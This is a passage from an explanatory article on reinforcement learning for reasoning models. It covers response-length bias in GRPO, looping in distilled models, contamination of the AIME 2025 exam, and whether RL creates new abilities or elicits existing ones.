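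Shrivastava and colleagues argue that dividing the loss by response length cannot explain why the Phi models' responses grew longer. They say that training divided the loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token had the same weight, and responses still lengthened. However, the formula in Abdin and colleagues' report divides by the length of each response, and Liu and colleagues list verl, the software used for both Microsoft projects, among the libraries with the length bias. Shrivastava and colleagues print the standard formula too, but explain that verl uses the token-level version by default. The formula in the earlier report may also be the standard one rather than the one used in training.

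Equal weighting penalizes long wrong answers more heavily, but it also gives long correct answers more influence. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that this reinforced the wordiness Phi-4-reasoning learned during SFT. Within a correct response, a repeated calculation gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

Learning only from shorter responses would shorten answers under either explanation, so GFPO does not settle which is right. It does show that much of the added text was unnecessary. On AIME 2025, the shortest-4 version kept 6.1 of the 8.2 points that GRPO had gained, with about half of the extra tokens. But its responses were still longer than the SFT model's on every test, so some of the growth may have been useful. On LiveCodeBench, GRPO added 3,600 tokens, but accuracy fell by a point. The model seems to have learned to write longer answers in mathematics and then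 done the same in coding, where it had never been rewarded for doing so. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which models give longer and longer responses to prompts they already answer correctly.

Experiments on audio questions offer some support for Papailiopoulos's view. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO made responses shrink almost to nothing, because the model could earn the reward without writing out its reasoning. When the researchers also rewarded good reasoning steps and set no penalty for length, responses kept growing. The choice of reward can therefore outweigh any tendency of the loss to lengthen answers.

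### Why reasoning models repeat themselves

Some long responses come instead from the SFT stage. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (December 2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues, including Papailiopoulos, examined why reasoning models sometimes repeat the same text until they run out of room. They tested nine open reasoning models on AIME 2024 and 2025, with 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

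All nine models looped at temperature zero, and larger models in the same family looped less. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was distilled from QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses, against 4% for its teacher. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop no more often, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning. Reinforcement learning made little difference in the one pair they could compare. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of its responses and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which adds reinforcement learning, in 45%, while Phi-4 itself barely looped.

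The team studied how learning errors cause loops by training small transformers to find a path through a graph. From a starting point, the path leads to a junction with five branches, only one of which reaches the goal. In the training examples, the path moves forward with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. A student that cannot tell the branches apart spreads the 0.7 evenly and gives each branch 0.14. Returning to the start, at 0.3, is now the most likely single move, so at temperature zero the student goes back every time. The trained transformer behaved much like this and reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, less than the 20% it would get by guessing a branch. (These are the figures from October 2026, when the team corrected an error in its graph experiments. Its main conclusions did not change.)

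A real response shows the same pattern. On an AIME problem about pairing letters, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that each pair was in alphabetical order. The team cut the response off where the final loop began and had both the model and its teacher continue from there 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 identified a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in one of the student's.

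Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In a second version of the graph task, all five branches at the junction were equally good choices, but the transformer came to favor some slightly and still favored them on later visits. It repeatedly tried the same branches at temperature zero and succeeded 44% of the time, compared with about 99% at higher temperatures.

Raising the temperature works well when the learning errors are small, but when they are large, the model stops looping and still takes many unnecessary steps. In a version of the first task whose training examples also explored wrong branches, the transformer took 67.4 steps on average at temperature 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect student. The OpenThinker3 students likewise wrote longer responses than their teacher, even at temperatures where they rarely looped. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a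 stopgap and suggest changing the training examples. In the second graph task, examples that favored unvisited branches eliminated the loops at temperature zero and raised accuracy to 100%.

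## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

A model may score higher after reinforcement learning because it has learned something new, or because it now does reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers call the second case elicitation. Papailiopoulos has given some support to both explanations. In February 2025 he suspected that reinforcement learning might be sharpening memories, and in May he wrote that it depends on what a model has learned earlier. But in January he had suggested a way to keep training a model at the edge of its ability, and in February he co-authored a paper in which small models learned to solve problems far harder than any in their original training data.

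### Had the models already seen the 2025 AIME problems?

Papailiopoulos had expected small distilled models to fail the 2025 AIME because its problems were new. Within days of the first half of the exam, he reported in a thread that they had scored 25–50%. He found it hard to believe that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could solve such problems when it could not multiply three-digit numbers. He then used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to look for similar problems, and found the first one on Quora.

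The exam problem is to find the sum of all bases b > 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and the Quora question is when b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. With b > 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70. A model that remembered the Quora page would have little left to do, but the solution is also short enough to find without it.

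Papailiopoulos was sympathetic to the argument that solving a near-copy of a known problem is still generalization, and he did not conclude that the gains were an illusion. But he would not rule out that GRPO is "amazing at sharpening memories along with math skills". Since only the final answer counts, GRPO rewards a recalled solution as much as a derived one. However, DeepSeek trained its small distilled models only by SFT on R1's responses, so GRPO could have affected them only through R1.

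*MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new mathematics competitions, credits Papailiopoulos with finding online matches for two more AIME problems. In all, it lists similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. Its scores, in percent, help show how much these matches could affect results.

| | AIME 2025 | HMMT, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 11.7 |
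| R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 49.2 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.0 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 41.7 |
| Problems with a similar version online | 26.7 | 3.3 |

The eight AIME matches could account for everything the smallest model solved on AIME, but the one HMMT match cannot explain its HMMT score. R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, so both were pretrained on the same web pages. Even if R1 solved every matched problem and V3 solved none, R1 would still lead by 18 points on AIME and 25 on HMMT without them. The search may have missed other matches, and R1's lead also reflects SFT. Still, the known matches are too few to explain most of the improvement, and the *MathArena* team judges that they did not affect the overall results, because most were among the easier problems.

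The thread casts doubt on a claim in the Phi-4-reasoning report, which came out less than three months later. Abdin and colleagues call AIME 2025 contamination-free because the exam came out after they had fixed their training data. The timing rules out copies of the exam, but not older problems like the one on Quora. They had also removed overlaps with AIME 2024 and more than twenty other benchmarks, which they could not do for an exam that did not yet exist. Phi's HMMT result is safer evidence, because reinforcement learning added 9.8 points there and the one matched problem could account for at most 3.3 of them.

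AIME 2024 results are more doubtful. Lemmata's *ai did well on the 2025 aime* treats it as somewhat reassuring that models scored about as well on the 2025 exam as on the 2024 one. The *MathArena* team adjusted for difficulty by comparing the models with human contestants in each year, and found that most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than their 2025 results would predict. QwQ-32B-Preview scored nearly 60 points higher than predicted.

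Controlled experiments show that the effect of contamination depends on when a model sees the material and how closely it resembles the test. Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget About Data Contamination?*, found that a model can forget even test examples repeated 144 times if it trains on enough other data, about five times the standard "Chinchilla" guideline of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Many modern models train on more than that. But *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training data contained problems equivalent in meaning to 78% of those in a CodeForces programming benchmark. Fine-tuning on such near-copies raised scores, including on problems from the same benchmark that had no copy in the training set.

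That last result supports Papailiopoulos's view that learning from near-copies can be a kind of generalization, though perhaps a narrow one. Neither experiment used reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether GRPO can recover a memory too weak to appear in an ordinary test, as his remark about sharpening would require.

### What repeated sampling reveals

Lambert made the general case for elicitation in the first half of 2025, in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. Post-training is everything done to a model after most of its pretraining. Lambert compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which a team keeps its chassis and engine but makes the car much faster by improving the aerodynamics. His team raised the average score of OLMoE Instruct, an open model, from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

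Lambert infers that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behavior already latent in the model, mainly because it needs so few problems. Researchers had fine-tuned models on as many as 14.3 million mathematics examples, yet reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems gave far better results. The comparison is suggestive, but it leaves out the many attempts a model makes at each problem. Lambert also accepts that post-training can teach new skills, and says the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new.

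A more direct test is to let the base model try each problem many times. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a NeurIPS best paper runner-up by Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University, compared models before and after RLVR across several model families, training algorithms and benchmarks in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass@1, but the base models overtook them on pass@k when k was large.

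Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@256 is

1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4%

If reinforcement learning raises the success rate from 2% to 90%, pass@1 rises by 88 points, while pass@256 can rise by only 0.6 points. The model becomes far more useful without solving any problem that was previously out of reach.

Pass@k can also fall. If, after training, the model solves eight of ten such problems 90% of the time and never solves the other two, its average pass@1 rises from 2% to 72%, but its pass@256 drops from 99.4% to 80%. The base model overtakes the trained model at about 80 attempts.

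Yue and colleagues also examined the reasoning itself using perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a given model. They found that the base model could already have produced the trained model's solutions. They conclude that the base model limits what RLVR-trained models can do, whereas distillation can add reasoning patterns from the teacher.

Lucky guesses at the final answer can inflate scores on this test. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. When k is large, a base model can therefore get credit for problems it cannot really solve. But guessing is much less likely to produce a working program, and Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in coding.

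### Does the result depend on how the model is trained?

Amrith Setlur and Aviral Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities when responses are limited to fewer than about 8,000 tokens, the set of training problems is narrow, and only the final answer is rewarded. The model then finds one successful approach and keeps making it more likely, which they call a "rich-gets-richer" effect. They note that even rewards for formatting or confidence can raise scores on easier benchmarks such as MATH500, but these rewards have not shown promising results on AIME and HMMT.

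In their own experiments, they used problems that a fine-tuned model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer rarely helped with these problems. When they also rewarded progress at intermediate steps, the model solved many of them. The training signal therefore mattered, although 256 failures do not prove that the original model was unable to solve a problem.

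Setlur and Kumar think a model can discover new strategies by chaining skills it already has. Many models are better at checking a step than at getting it right the first time, so reinforcement learning would favor longer responses with more checks and retries, as in Papailiopoulos's hypothesis about verbosity. The model may then learn to write chains that the base model would almost never produce.

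A calculation shows how this could beat repeated sampling. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem in about 0.1% of attempts, so its pass@256 is 22%. If it learns to check each step perfectly and try it up to four times, it completes each step 93.75% of the time and solves the problem in 52% of single attempts. The model already had every skill in the chain, but after training, one attempt succeeds more often than 256 did before. Real models do not check perfectly, and their errors are not independent, so actual gains would be smaller.

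The order of the training stages may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies during training. From each copy they ran GRPO directly, SFT alone, and SFT followed by GRPO, all on the same questions. They tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

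GRPO applied directly to a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. It also raised pass@32, an effect Bansal and colleagues call expansion. When GRPO followed SFT, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly. The researchers suggest that SFT had already trained the model on solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning refined what the model had already learned.

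This conflicts less directly with Yue and colleagues than it seems to, because 32 attempts are not many. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a pass@32 of only 15%, but a pass@1,024 above 99%. Direct GRPO could raise pass@32 considerably by making such rare successes common. The comparison does show that the effect of reinforcement learning on pass@32 can depend on the training stage before it. SFT alone also raised pass@32 substantially, and with about 23 different solutions to each question, it reached a higher pass@32 than direct GRPO.

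Phi-4-reasoning-plus had the kind of training that led to sharpening in these experiments, because the Phi team drew its reinforcement learning problems from the same collection it had used for SFT. But Phi is 14 times larger, and its SFT data came from a much stronger model, so the result may not apply to it.

Researchers can tell which training stage gave a model an ability only by testing the same model before and after each stage. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 do not show this, because they came from finished systems that had been through every stage.

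In May 2025 Papailiopoulos wrote that "Guess and Check", an apt description of RLVR, would not work without world models learned earlier. A world model is a system's internal representation of how some part of the world works. Bansal and colleagues' results support the weaker claim that earlier learning matters. On the harder MATH benchmark, direct GRPO was less effective than SFT until the researchers added 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, to the pretraining data. Making the model four times larger raised its scores but did not increase the gain from GRPO. Some runs from the earliest copies of the model did not improve. These results do not show that the model had lacked a world model rather than familiarity with mathematical text.

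### Can a model train itself on harder problems?

If reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes gets right, the choice of problems matters. In January 2025 Papailiopoulos suggested training problem generators that work at the edge of a model's ability. GRPO requires a group of responses to contain both right and wrong answers. A group of eight does so 99% of the time when the success rate is 50%, but only 15% of the time when it is 2%. A fixed set of problems eventually becomes too easy as the model improves, but a generator could keep supplying problems of useful difficulty.

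In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild, Papailiopoulos and colleagues tested a related idea using self-training instead of RLVR. The model answered problems slightly harder than those it had seen, then learned to reproduce its own answers through ordinary supervised training. It received no rewards, and no verifier checked its answers except in one comparison on mazes.

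In the simplest experiment, a 14-million-parameter transformer learned addition from 2 million correct examples with numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. In each later round, it answered 50,000 problems that were one digit longer and trained on its own answers. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although the only correct answers it had been given were for problems of up to 16 digits. A model trained to copy strings of up to 10 digits went on to copy strings of more than 120 digits.

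Without a filter, the models failed at harder tasks because errors in one round produced more errors in the next. After seven rounds of multiplication, the model correctly multiplied two 6-digit numbers only 13.7% of the time. The team then trained five models separately and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. For 5-digit by 6-digit problems, this raised the share of correct answers in the training data from 31% to 93.3%. When the team also removed suspiciously short answers, the models became nearly perfect at multiplying two 9-digit numbers by round 31.

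Voting also worked on mazes. Models trained on paths of up to 9 steps learned to find paths of 30 steps, and voting did about as well as a program that checked the paths. This supports the fingerprint idea in Papailiopoulos's January post, if the fingerprint is agreement among answers. But errors that passed the filter tended to persist. In the addition task, the models became less accurate over time on examples they had answered wrongly.

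These results count against the strongest version of the elicitation view. Each round only reinforced something the model could already do, but after many rounds it could solve problems far beyond its original range. But the conditions were unusually favorable. The first examples had already taught the model how to add, and the later problems needed the same procedure at greater length. Length also gave the team an exact measure of difficulty, which most real problems lack. When multiplication examples left out the intermediate steps, the models could not solve even slightly larger problems, so they had no correct solutions of their own to train on.

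The experiment also did not test Papailiopoulos's problem generator, because a simple program wrote the problems and the models wrote only the answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly claims that reinforcement learning itself can take a model beyond its base model's abilities when it uses a curriculum, or planned sequence of training problems.

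### When is an ability new?

Part of the disagreement is about the word "new". A language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, so it also gives every possible solution some probability. If "new" means impossible for the base model, reinforcement learning can never create a new ability, and neither can distillation. The word is useful only if it means that the base model is unlikely to find a solution within a set number of attempts.

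Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. Its pass@256 is about 0.03%, and its chance of at least one success in a million attempts is 63%. If training raises the success rate to 50%, a researcher who allows 256 attempts would call the ability new, and one who allows a million would call it elicited. Yue and colleagues can be right about the same model as Setlur and Kumar because they ask different questions. Yue and colleagues ask whether the base model could have found the solution given many attempts. Setlur and Kumar are more interested in whether training produces long chains of reasoning that the base model would be very unlikely to write.

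The limit also matters during training. R1-Zero sampled 16 responses per question, so on a problem with a success rate of one in a million, it would almost never have had a correct response to learn from. It could still have learned to solve such a problem by first improving on easier ones, as Lee and colleagues' models did with longer sums. A base model's pass@k on a hard problem therefore shows what reinforcement learning can reinforce at the start, but it does not by itself limit what the model can learn from a long sequence of training problems.
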